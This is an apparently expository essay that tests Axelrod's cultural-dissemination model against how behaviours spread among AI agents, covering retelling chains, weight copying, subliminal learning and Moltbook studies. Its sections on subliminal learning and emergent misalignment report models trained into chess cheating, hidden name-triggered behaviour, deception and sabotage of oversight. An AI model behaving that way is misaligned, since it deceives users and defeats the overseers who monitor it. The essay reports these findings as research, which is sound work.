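To see what bias does to the adoption curve, take the earlier case of N agents who agree on everything except the innovation and can all reach one another. All pairs that differ are equally similar, so homophily plays no part. Under Axelrod's rule, an agent copies one that differs from it with probability c = (F − 1)/F, whichever of them has the innovation.

Now let agents take up the innovation with probability c(1 + b) and drop it with probability c. With five features and b = 0.05, these chances are 84 and 80 percent. Multiplying the gain in the earlier equation by 1 + b and subtracting the loss gives

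dA/dt = c × (N − 1 − A)/(N − 1) × (1 + b(A + 1)),

where A is again the number of adopters. If b is zero, the last factor is 1, and only the innovator adds to the average growth. If b is positive, every adopter adds to it as well. While adopters are still rare, the solution is approximately

A = (1 + b)/b × (exp(bct) − 1),

which is exponential growth. With b = 0.05, the number of adopters eventually doubles about every 17 units of time, until the innovation starts to run out of agents to convert. The table gives the times for 1,000 agents with five features.

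| Share of the other agents that have adopted | No bias | b = 0.01 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 132 | 90 | 45 |
| 50% | 866 | 281 | 96 |
| 90% | 2,875 | 522 | 149 |

(The columns with bias ignore chance differences between runs, which make the true average curve rise somewhat later.)

Without bias, the curve flattens from the start, but with bias it is S-shaped if b is greater than about 1/N, because each early adopter then speeds growth more than it slows it by leaving one fewer agent to convert. For 1,000 agents, this threshold is an advantage of only 0.1 percent, although the bend is easy to see only when b is several times larger. Tilles and Fontanari needed many neighbours and many traits per feature to get a clear S-curve, but a slight preference for the new trait is enough to produce one.

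Bias also removes the limit on speed. In this example, neutral copying never adds more than 0.8 adopters per unit of time on average, but with b = 0.05 the peak is about ten.

A trait with a small disadvantage (b = −0.05) stops spreading at about 19 adopters, whether there are a thousand agents or a million. At that point, losses balance what the innovator adds. A researcher might attribute the stall to frozen borders, although every agent can still influence every other.

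If the innovator can give up the new trait, even a favoured innovation usually disappears. With an advantage of 5 percent, a trait that starts with one agent takes over in about 4.8 percent of runs. That is still far more than the 0.1 percent expected without an advantage in a population of 1,000.

### Retelling and cultural attraction

Bias requires at least two traits to choose between, so researchers study transformation by itself using chains in which each agent receives one text, rewrites it and passes on the result, as in the game of telephone. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran such chains for 50 steps with six models and 20 initial texts. Agents had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it.

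They wanted to test for cultural attraction, the tendency of repeated retelling to pull different starting texts towards similar forms, called attractors. For properties such as length and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), they fitted a straight line to the initial and final values:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If the slope s is 1 and the intercept I is 0, a chain preserves the property on average. If s is 0, the final value doesn't depend on the initial one. When s is between −1 and 1, repeatedly feeding the result back into the equation leads to a fixed point at I/(1 − s). Perez and colleagues take this point as the attractor's position and define the attractor's strength as 1 − s.

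Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and soon fell to almost zero. Attraction was weakest when agents rephrased a text and strongest when they continued it, so agents with more freedom moved further from the text they had received.

A pull that is strong over a whole chain can be very hard to detect in a single copy. If a 50-step chain has a strength of 0.9 and each step pulls equally hard, one retelling closes only about 4.5 percent of the gap to the attractor. Testing only one step can also rank models in the wrong order. When models wrote texts inspired by the previous one, Mistral 7B was less toxic than Llama 3 8B after the first step, but Llama was much less toxic after nine steps.

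Strength in this sense measures how little a chain's final text depends on its starting text, not how similar the final texts are to one another. With both Llama 3 models, the positivity of the final texts clustered around two values. Fitting a straight line still gives a single attractor, which may lie between the clusters, where few texts end up.

*Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* describes an earlier chain in which the movement was not smooth. The stories alternated between periods of stability and bursts of change, and their meaning stayed similar from the 14th to the 41st retelling. The word "magic" lasted through almost the whole chain, while "learn" soon disappeared. This was only one chain, but newer experiments have found similar tendencies in wording and style.

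Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had four models rephrase sentences 50 times in a row. When the software always chose the most likely next token, most chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5 alternated between "begin" and "start", while Llama 3.1 alternated between "The story commences" and "The narrative begins". With random sampling, the chains produced new sentences for longer. Some sentences still recurred when two different models took turns.

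In the experiments by Perez and colleagues, more randomness strengthened attraction when agents rephrased a text or took inspiration from it. This is compatible with random sampling slowing repetition, since the wording of a text can keep changing while its tone moves towards the same point. Images narrow in a similar way. In an experiment described in *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), AI systems repeatedly turned text into images and back, and 700 such chains ended in just 12 dominant motifs.

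Conversation can also pull agents towards a model's typical style. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics. When both agents ran on the same model, their messages moved towards the style and content typical of that model, even without opposing roles. In mixed pairs, agents moved towards their partner's typical style and content to different degrees. Partners of Claude Haiku took on traits such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. So how easily a style spreads depends on both the model it comes from and the model that receives it.

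Sometimes the copy even reverses the original. In *Stance Drift* (2026), language models that passed on an argument often failed to preserve its position, and changes to the prompt, format and sampling helped only partly. The models sometimes mishandled negations or treated a cautious argument in favour as one against. An agent that reads such a copy may adopt the opposite of what the first agent proposed, which Axelrod's rule does not allow.

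Attraction also weakens the link between contact and similarity. In Axelrod's model, two groups with a frozen border between them stay different. If agents in both groups keep rewriting their texts with the same base model, the groups can become alike without contact. Groups that use different base models may keep different styles because their attractors differ.

### Can bias be one more parameter?

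A defender of Axelrod's model can reply that it only needs an extra parameter, like the b in the calculation above. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* supports this approach. It reports that small individual biases grow as agents debate, for example in investment recommendations, and presents a physics-style model that predicts when a group will get stuck on a biased decision.

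The naming game shows where a fixed parameter falls short. Flint and colleagues compared their populations with a classical model in which each agent has a constant preference for one word. It reproduced the cases in which interaction strengthened the initial preference, but not those in which interaction created or reversed one. In LLM agents, the preference depends on what they remember. A researcher who wants to add bias to Axelrod's model therefore needs to measure several things, separately for each base model:

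- **Taking up and dropping the trait.** Agents need equal exposure in both directions. Telling 84 percent from 80 percent takes about 1,440 trials each way for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.
- **The effect of memory.** The trials must include the histories that agents build up in the population, because tests with an empty memory would miss the bias towards M.
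- **Change without contact.** *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* compares agents that discuss a topic with agents that don't, and attributes only the difference to social influence. It also finds that drift differs between models.
- **The accuracy of copies.** For each trait an agent reads, the researcher records how often it produces each possible trait. With ten traits, that is a table of 100 probabilities.

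With such measurements, the outcome is often predictable. Flint and colleagues let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting one with memory j. For a very large population, this gives

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where the sum covers all pairs of memories i and j. The equation identified which word would win, and also explained why two pairs of words never led to agreement in large populations of Llama agents.

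Measuring every probability quickly becomes impractical as the number of names grows. Two names and five remembered meetings require 1,365 probabilities for each model and pair of names. With ten names, each meeting has 100 possible outcomes instead of four, and the number of possible memories exceeds ten billion. Beyond a handful of traits, a researcher has to assume that agents respond to some summary of their memory, such as how often each name appears in it, and test that assumption too.

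## Does copying change one feature at a time?

When an agent in Axelrod's model copies a neighbour, one feature changes and the other F − 1 stay the same. The formula for the starting rate and the thresholds between consensus and fragmentation both depend on this. Some AI agents copy in roughly this way, but others adopt several or all behaviours in one step.

### Four ways to copy

| Route | What the copier receives | How long it lasts | What selects the source |
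|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a peer's output | Text in its prompt | Until the text leaves the context | Whatever the agent finds or the software shows it |
| Taking over a skill or memory file | Stored text with all its instructions | Until someone edits or deletes the file | A user, a developer or the agent, usually by topic |
| Training on a peer's outputs | Changed weights that make such outputs more likely | Until further training | The developer who picks the teacher |
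| Copying a peer's weights | Everything the peer has learned in training | Until further training | Often a performance score |

Reading comes closest to Axelrod's rule of copying one feature at a time. An agent that sees "R4" on a wiki page can start using the label without changing anything else. It may also adopt an answer format from the same page, but another agent may adopt only one of the two.

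A skill file is more like the "packages" that Axelrod wondered about. A skill for writing reports might prescribe a structure, a tone and a list of checks, so an agent that installs it acquires three traits at once. The traits appear together, and only in tasks for which the agent loads the skill. Anyone can break up the package by deleting a line from the file. Shared memories are bundled more loosely because the software usually fetches only the notes that seem relevant to the current task, so parts of another agent's memory take effect at different times.

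### Copying every feature at once

Copying weights is the opposite extreme. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, used it to train groups of game-playing agents at DeepMind:

1. Start 10 to 80 agents with different random weights and different hyperparameters, which are settings that control training, such as the learning rate.
2. Train each agent separately by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.
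3. After one to ten million steps, rank the agents by their rewards in the last ten episodes of play.
4. If an agent is in the bottom 20 percent, pick an agent at random from the top 20 percent, and replace the weak agent's weights and hyperparameters with the strong agent's.
5. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and continue training.

On 15 levels of a 3D game environment, this method raised the best agent's average score to 106 percent of human performance, from 93 percent when 40 agents were trained without any copying. Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, later adapted the method for any type of model and used it to train a speech generator.

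In step 4, every learned behaviour changes at once, and the source is chosen for its performance. Even if two agents play in completely different ways, one will still overwrite the other. The only similarity required is that both networks have the same architecture, since the weights would not fit otherwise.

A habit that has no effect on the score can spread because a successful agent happens to have it, which geneticists call hitchhiking. Suppose 40 agents all update together, and those with the habit always rank at the top. The eight weakest agents copy the eight strongest, so each strong agent is copied once per round on average. The habit spreads from one agent to two, four and eight, then gains eight agents per round, and reaches all 40 after about seven rounds. But if the first agent with the habit drops into the bottom fifth before any other agent has copied it, it replaces the habit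 by copying a stronger agent, and the habit disappears.

Reinforcement learners can also imitate one another's actions without sharing weights. In behavioural cloning, the simplest method, a learner trains to predict what a demonstrator does in each situation. The demonstrations cover only some situations, but training on them may also change the learner's behaviour in others, because the same weights control both. In on-policy distillation, a related method for language models, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores how likely it would have been to write the same text. Since neither method copies the demonstrator's weights, experiments are needed to find out how many features change.

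### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training on a peer's outputs might seem to pass on only what those outputs show. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that it can pass on other traits as well, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Instructions tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
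2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything but numbers.
4. A student with the same base model trains on the remaining sequences, without the teacher's instructions.
5. The experimenter asks the student for its favourite animal.

After this training, the student may name the cat far more often than before, although the training data contained only numbers. How often depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 sequences. A student answered "cat" 3 percent of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87 percent of the time when training could change only a very small add-on called a LoRA adapter.

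Nief and colleagues found the effect only with adapters, most strongly at intermediate sizes, and concluded that it was an artefact of the method. Feng and colleagues showed that this peak disappears if each adapter size has its own learning rate. They also found that students without an adapter acquire the preference if trained on far more data. The effect is therefore real, but the strength of this kind of copying depends on training settings that have no counterpart in Axelrod's model.

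Behaviour more consequential than a preference for animals can pass on in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students answered in French 23.5 percent of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's.

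A trait acquired through numbers can affect images. When Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026) used a student to interpret prompts for an image generator, the generator drew the student's preferred animal more often.

However, the student does not always end up with the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students from teachers with 30 different preferences in each of several categories, such as colours and cities, and measured how much each possible answer gained in log-probability. In 75.3 percent of 900 tests, another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. When the teacher loved vermilion, "red" gained 10.89 and "vermilion" only 0.16. An observer who counted only "vermilion" answers would see almost no adoption, even though training had changed the student's preferences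 considerably.

The trait may also stay hidden until the prompt matches the one used in training, even though the change to the weights lasts. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using the base model's default instructions. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with those instructions, but in only 12.9 percent without any instructions.

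### A similarity gate in the weights

Subliminal learning looks like homophily, since it works best when teacher and student have the same base model. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues could pass on a love of owls between copies of one model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with a skill. They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student with the same base model improved from 27.3 to 59.8 percent accuracy at counting letters. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for a control student. It reached 80.9 percent when they taught it to count directly.

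*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction such as "you love owls" pushes a model's internal activity in a certain direction, and training a student model on the numbers the first model then generates reproduces much of that push. The paper also found that part of the direction is specific to each model, so it has less effect in another model.

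"The same base model" covers several kinds of similarity, such as the same random starting weights and the same order of training data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested these separately in small models with 160 million parameters. They counted a student as successful if it preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

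| Teacher and student share | Successful students | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| The whole base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

More similarity thus generally means more influence, as in Axelrod's model. In his model, however, agents with nothing in common cannot influence each other at all, while AI models with different base models still seem to do so slightly. Tang and colleagues even found some transfer between models of different architectures. If such transfers add up over repeated rounds of training, a difference in base model slows the spread of a trait but does not permanently block it.

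Transfer also depends on which agent teaches and which learns, whereas Axelrod's similarity is the same in both directions. Tang and colleagues used versions of a model from different points in its training as teachers and students. The amount of transfer was close to a score for how well the teacher teaches multiplied by a score for how well the student learns, with a correction for versions close together in training. This formula accounted for 95 to 98 percent of the variation. Some versions taught well but learned badly, so a trait could pass easily from one agent to another but hardly at all in the other direction.

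The most important difference from Axelrod's model is that copying one trait does not make two AI models more likely to copy another. Copying depends on whether they started from the same weights, and acquiring a preference for owls does not change that. Convergence in Axelrod's model depends on a feedback in which similarity increases influence and influence increases similarity, and that feedback is missing here.

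The gate also matters less for other methods and data. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base model when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every next word. Preferences can also pass between different base models through a teacher's ordinary answers, even after a filter has removed every mention of the preference. Feng and colleagues attribute this to traces of meaning that remain in the text. AI agents mostly exchange meaningful text, so influence between them may depend less on a shared base model than the experiments with numbers suggest.

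### One narrow lesson, many changes

The strongest evidence against one-feature copying is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in many other areas. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48.

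When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model had apparently learned not only how to write such code but also something about the kind of author who would write it. But this contrast may not hold for every model. In Nadaf's tests of a 14-billion-parameter model, the course version produced at least as many misaligned answers as the original.

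Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same broad shift in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* after training models on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. They traced much of it to one internal feature, which they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

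Such a reversal would also change many features at once, although its speed may be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly fast recovery was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were equalised, models could again switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

But the other behaviours do not all move together. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight behaviours before and after, on subjects outside the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase. The average change across all datasets and behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's figure may reflect a loss of ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tests.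 Qwen's figure may be low because the adapter reached only some parts of its unusual architecture.

The changes can be very uneven. Gemma-4-31B's score for deception rose by 0.425, while its scores for sycophancy and hallucination rose by only about 0.01 and 0.001. (Models often gave deceptive answers in this test even before training, so the actual rate of deception rose by less.) Similarly, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

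Which behaviours change may depend more on the teacher model than on the training text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the two using distillation, with a misaligned teacher scoring text that another model had written. Students of a teacher that had learned to give bad medical tutoring gave misaligned answers about 52 percent of the time across four kinds of task, whether the text came from a bad medical tutor or from a model that wrote bad sports summaries. With the sports teacher, the figures were 13 and 16 percent. The text still affected how much misalignment passed on. When students wrote their own answers for a misaligned teacher to score, the share of misaligned test answers rose from 7 percent before training to 67 percent after training on general prompts and 25 percent after training on maths problems.

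### What coupling does in the model

Coupled features change together when an agent copies. In Axelrod's example, agent 82330 copied one trait from 67730, which raised their similarity from 40 to 60 percent but removed the only trait 82330 shared with 87254. If it had copied the whole culture instead, its similarity with 67730 would have risen to 100 percent, and it could still interact with 87254 because both would have a 7 in second place.

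The starting rate changes as well. Suppose a neighbour still interacts with the innovator with a probability equal to their similarity, m/F, but then copies everything. The innovation always comes along, so the factor 1/(F − m) drops out of the formula. Each of the other F − 1 features matches with chance 1/q, so m averages (F − 1)/q, and

v = (F − 1)/(qF).

With five features and ten traits per feature, the possible rules give these starting rates:

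| What an interaction changes | v |
|---|---|
| One differing feature (Axelrod's rule) | 0.022 |
| Two differing features at random | 0.044 |
| The whole culture | 0.080 |
| The whole culture, whatever the similarity | 1 |

The last row is the same as Tilles and Fontanari's result for the voter model. F and q alone therefore no longer determine the starting rate, which can vary 45-fold depending on how many features change together and whether similarity matters.

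Copying whole cultures is faster than copying one feature at a time, but it does not necessarily make consensus more likely. Borders often reopen in Axelrod's model because copying one feature at a time creates new mixtures of traits. Copying whole cultures creates no mixtures, except around the innovator, which keeps its own trait. The border between two cultures with nothing in common can then open only if a third culture replaces one of them. An innovation might therefore spread quickly at first and then stop at borders that Axelrod's rule would have dissolved. If the source is chosen by performance, as in population-based training, there are no such borders. The thresholds for q come from models that copy one feature at a time, so they apply to neither case.

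With emergent misalignment, a copier can also acquire traits that were absent from the training examples. Suppose two agents share three of five features, with ten possible traits per feature, and one copies a trait on which they differ. Suppose also that each of the copier's other four features has a one-half chance of getting a random trait. The copy adds one agreement, but the side effects destroy an average of 1.35 agreements (3 × 0.5 × 0.9) and create only 0.05. The two agents therefore become less similar on average, which can never happen under Axelrod's rule.

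Agents that train separately can acquire the same side effect, which can open a border between them without any contact. Nadaf compared models that had trained separately on different kinds of bad advice. The changes inside the models pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 expected by chance. Suppose a frozen border consists of ten neighbouring pairs, where no agent belongs to two pairs and the agents in each pair have nothing in common. If separate training gives each agent a 20 percent chance of acquiring the same side effect, both agents in a pair acquire it 4 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten pairs can interact again is then 1 − 0.96^10, or 34 percent. How long the border lasts depends on what the agents train on, which F and q do not describe.

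### Can coupled features be counted as one?

One could defend the model by counting features that always change together as a single feature. This would make F smaller and leave the rest of the mathematics the same. The next table shows the effect when every feature has ten traits.

| F after merging | Starting rate v | Neighbours with nothing in common at the start | Very large square lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
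| 5 | 0.022 | 59% | Consensus |
| 4 | 0.028 | 66% | Consensus |
| 3 | 0.037 | 73% | Consensus |
| 2 | 0.050 | 81% | Fragmentation |
| 1 | 0 | 90% | Fragmentation |

Merging features makes an innovation start faster, but merging enough of them prevents it from taking over. In the last row, all behaviour counts as a single feature, so the innovator has nothing in common with anyone and its innovation never spreads. But when agents copy all of another agent's behaviour at once, regardless of similarity, the innovation starts faster than in any other case. The reply therefore can't work for weight copying, because the model would also need a different rule for who copies whom.

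Merging also makes it unclear how many traits the new feature has. Two features with ten traits each have 100 combinations. If only ten occur, the merged feature has ten traits and v is 0.028, as in the table. If all 100 occur equally often, and the innovation is on one of the three unmerged features, v is 0.019, less than before merging.

The reply is strongest where features are inseparable. This is true of a skill file as long as nobody edits it, and Nadaf's main experiment suggests it might also be true of emergent misalignment. Four unrelated subjects shared a small set of internal directions in the model before any harmful training. Blocking these directions during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, but also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

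Other evidence suggests the coupling is only partial. Feng and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who kept the bad behaviour narrow by penalising the model for departing from its original answers. Whether the behaviours count as one feature or several would then depend on the training method. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that some models gave harmful answers while still identifying as aligned AI systems, whereas in others behaviour and self-description changed together.

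Domingues and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much a single feature would leave out. The usual single score for misalignment left about 40 percent of the variation between their eight-behaviour profiles unexplained. When two retrained models had exactly the same score, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what sampling noise would produce.

Statistical summaries don't show which features change together during copying either. Zhao and colleagues reduced 79 behavioural features to six broader factors, but these describe how existing models differ. Two features can be correlated across models and still change separately when one agent copies another. To justify merging correlated features, a researcher would need to train the same model on one of them several times and check that the others change with it every time. The benchmark by Domingues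 and colleagues could measure these changes, but they trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so their results can't yet show which behaviours reliably change together.

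## Does a new behaviour start with one agent? Evidence from open agent populations

In Tilles and Fontanari's model, an innovation starts with one agent, so every later adopter must have copied it, directly or through others. In a population of AI agents, several may start the same behaviour. Copies of one base model often respond alike to the same obstacle, and a change to software they all use can change the behaviour of thousands of them at once.

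### What independent invention does to the curve

Take again N agents that agree on everything except the innovation and can all reach one another. Let R be the number without it and c the chance that two agents who differ interact, (F − 1)/F. Suppose that each agent without the innovation also has a chance μ per unit of time of inventing it. The average number of adopters A then grows by

dA/dt = R × (c/(N − 1) + μ).

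If μ is zero, this is the earlier equation for copying alone. A positive μ makes the curve rise faster without changing its shape. With 1,000 agents and five features, c/(N − 1) is about 0.0008. If each agent has one chance in 1,250 of inventing the behaviour per unit of time, invention adds as much to the average growth as the innovator does, and half of the population has adopted the behaviour after 433 units of time instead of 866.

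### Influence, similarity and common cause

If two linked agents adopt the same behaviour, one may have influenced the other. They may also be linked because they are similar, and may each have adopted the behaviour anyway. Or the same outside event, such as a new instruction, may have reached both.

*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that influence and homophily cannot, in general, be separated using purely observational network data. Two agents may have connected because of a similarity that the data don't record, such as their owners' interests. Researchers can match each exposed agent with a similar unexposed one, but only on the characteristics they have recorded. The Chirper studies faced the same problem.

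| Explanation | Timing | Randomised exposure | Isolated control agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Adoption follows exposure | Exposed agents adopt more often | Adopt less often |
| Similarity | Some agents adopt before exposure | Makes no difference | Adopt as often |
| Common cause | Adoptions bunch after the event, among unlinked agents too | Makes no difference | Adopt as often, if the event reaches them |

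Timing can rule out copying when an agent shows a behaviour before encountering it elsewhere, but it can't prove copying, since an agent may read about a behaviour and then arrive at it for its own reasons.

Randomised exposure deals with this because the experimenter decides by lot which agents see the behaviour, so similarity no longer determines who is exposed. The experimenter also runs isolated control agents, with the same base model, instructions and task but no contact with other agents, to measure how often agents invent the behaviour alone. Suppose 30 of 100 exposed agents adopt a behaviour and 12 of 100 isolated ones do. If exposure never stops an agent from adopting the behaviour, it accounts for 18 of the 30 adoptions, and the other 12 would have happened anyway.

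Showing that invention is rare takes many observations. If 100 isolated agents have 38 chances each and none invents the behaviour, the true rate is below about one in 1,250 per chance, with 95 percent confidence. This only just rules out a rate at which invention among 1,000 agents would matter as much as the innovator.

### Moltbook's first eight months

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, modelled on Reddit, that opened in January 2026. Agents post in topical forums called submolts, comment on posts and vote on them. People set the agents up and write their instructions, and the agents visit the site on a schedule.

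*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents, from 27 January to 6 October. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell more than tenfold. By the end, only a few tens of new agents became active each day.

Such a burst can look like the spread of a behaviour. Suppose 2 percent of agents use a phrase from their first post, and no other agent copies it. The number of agents that have used it rises steeply during the launch, then levels off at about 3,700 once few new agents are arriving. A researcher therefore needs to measure the share of active agents that use the phrase, not the running total.

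De Marzo, Marin and Garcia also cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. An owner who gives the same new instruction to 88 agents creates 88 adopters without any contact between them.

### One file that thousands of agents follow

Moltbook's instruction files are a common cause of changes in its agents' behaviour. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents fetch a checklist from the site's server and carry it out, every 30 minutes by default. In archived copies of the instruction files, the researchers found six changes over 40 days. Agents responded at once to hard limits, such as a cap on how often they could post. They ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. A redesign of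 the checklist at the start of March halved the number of posts per day.

If agents check their instructions every 30 minutes at evenly spread times, and all obey, the number that have adopted a new step rises in a straight line until all have adopted it after half an hour. If some check less often, adoption is fastest at the start and slows later. Copying between agents can produce a similar curve, but a researcher can use the archived files to see whether a new behaviour began just after an instruction changed.

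### Do agents adapt, or just sort themselves?

Li, Han and colleagues followed 42 submolts over 18 weeks. Posts within a submolt became more alike on average, while posts across the site became more varied. But only some submolts changed significantly, with 12 converging and eight diverging. Differences in vocabulary between submolts grew by about a third.

Agents that stayed long did not become more alike. Li, Han and colleagues therefore attribute the change mainly to sorting, meaning that newcomers already fitted the submolt they joined and agents that fitted it stayed active longer. This is almost the reverse of Axelrod's model, in which agents keep the same neighbours and change their traits.

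However, they measured a newcomer's fit by its first post in the submolt. An agent that posts in a forum about trading will probably write about trading, whatever it does elsewhere, and may have read the forum first. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9 percent of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. Some of what looks like sorting could therefore be rapid adaptation. A better test would measure fit using posts the agent wrote elsewhere before it joined.

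Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, also found that agents' posts hardly moved towards the content of the agents they interacted with, which they call "interaction without influence". But both studies compared the overall meaning of posts. An agent that started to use a new label would barely change on that measure, so a single trait could still spread despite these results.

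### Local norms and declared personas

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the activity of 148,000 agents in the first month and reached a different conclusion in *MoltNet*. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 submolts and had a language model judge whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear norm. In 130 submolts, or 69 percent, at least one group met this test. They also found that agents objected when posts broke local conventions.

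Recurring patterns show that a norm exists, but not how it spread. Agents may have copied one another, received the same template, or responded to the same topic. One prolific agent could also produce a pattern alone. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, compared five communities on Moltbook with communities of the same names on Reddit. On Moltbook, 34 percent of authors posted in more than one of the five, compared with 0.5 percent on Reddit, and the most active 1 percent produced nearly half of the content. These shared authors accounted for much of the apparent similarity between the Moltbook communities. When a habit appears in a second community, an agent that already had it may have started posting there.

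The evidence that agents drift away from their declared personas is also hard to interpret. Feng, Huang and colleagues compared each agent's posts and comments with its profile. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 over the first seven days. When they paired profiles with other agents' activity at random, the median was 0.491. So the agents started close to the random baseline and ended slightly below it. Influence from others, the site's instructions or the available topics could all cause such a drift.

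They also report that many agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post than before it. Votes may encourage posting, but the launch burst could also explain this. An agent's early posts had the largest audience, so its most upvoted post would tend to come early even if votes had no effect on how much the agent posted.

### A behaviour with an exact marker

The best candidate for a discrete trait on Moltbook is a token-trading protocol called mbc-20. Every post that uses it contains a fixed piece of code, so a text search can identify and date each use. Feng, Huang and colleagues found that these posts made up 57 percent of their collection. On 9 February there were 356,389 of them, 96 percent of that day's posts. They appeared in 47 of the 160 submolts unrelated to token trading.

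These are counts of posts, not adopters, so the posts from 9 February could come from 100,000 agents that posted three or four times each, or from 1,000 that posted more than 350 times each. An adoption curve would need the date each agent first used the protocol and, to show whether the agent stopped, the dates of its later opportunities to use it. The prospect of owning tokens also gave owners a reason to tell their agents to join in.

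The collections differ on the date and size of the burst. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, posting surged on 11 and 12 February, to 148,897 posts a day. That is less than half the number of mbc-20 posts that Feng, Huang and colleagues count for 9 February. Until someone reconciles the two collections, the steepest part of any mbc-20 curve will depend on which one a researcher uses.

### Does adoption level off with exposure?

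In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) tested how exposure affects adoption on Moltbook. They searched three weeks of records from 90,704 agents for sequences of two to five words that appeared in the posts of at least two agents. They treated the earliest post with each sequence as the origin and later ones as adoptions. This gave 10,323 cascades with 8.6 million adoptions, and 97 percent of the cascades were phrases or other text.

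Their test distinguishes three patterns. The chance of adopting may rise in a straight line with exposure (simple contagion), accelerate (complex contagion), or rise by less and less. They fitted the equation

log-odds of adoption = −4.88 + 0.328x − 0.0074x²,

where x is the number of exposures. Because the last term is negative, they concluded that adoption levels off, and they describe the observed curve in the same way. But the equation gives log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of adopting divided by the chance of not adopting. Converted into probabilities, and assuming that x is a plain count, it gives:

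| Exposures | Fitted chance of adoption |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 8.8% |
| 20 | 21.8% |
| 30 | 15.4% |

The fitted chance rises at an increasing rate for about the first dozen exposures, then more slowly, and falls after about 22. The fall may be an artefact, because an equation with a negative squared term must eventually turn down. So the negative term does not rule out complex contagion at low exposure, where most decisions to adopt a new behaviour would be made.

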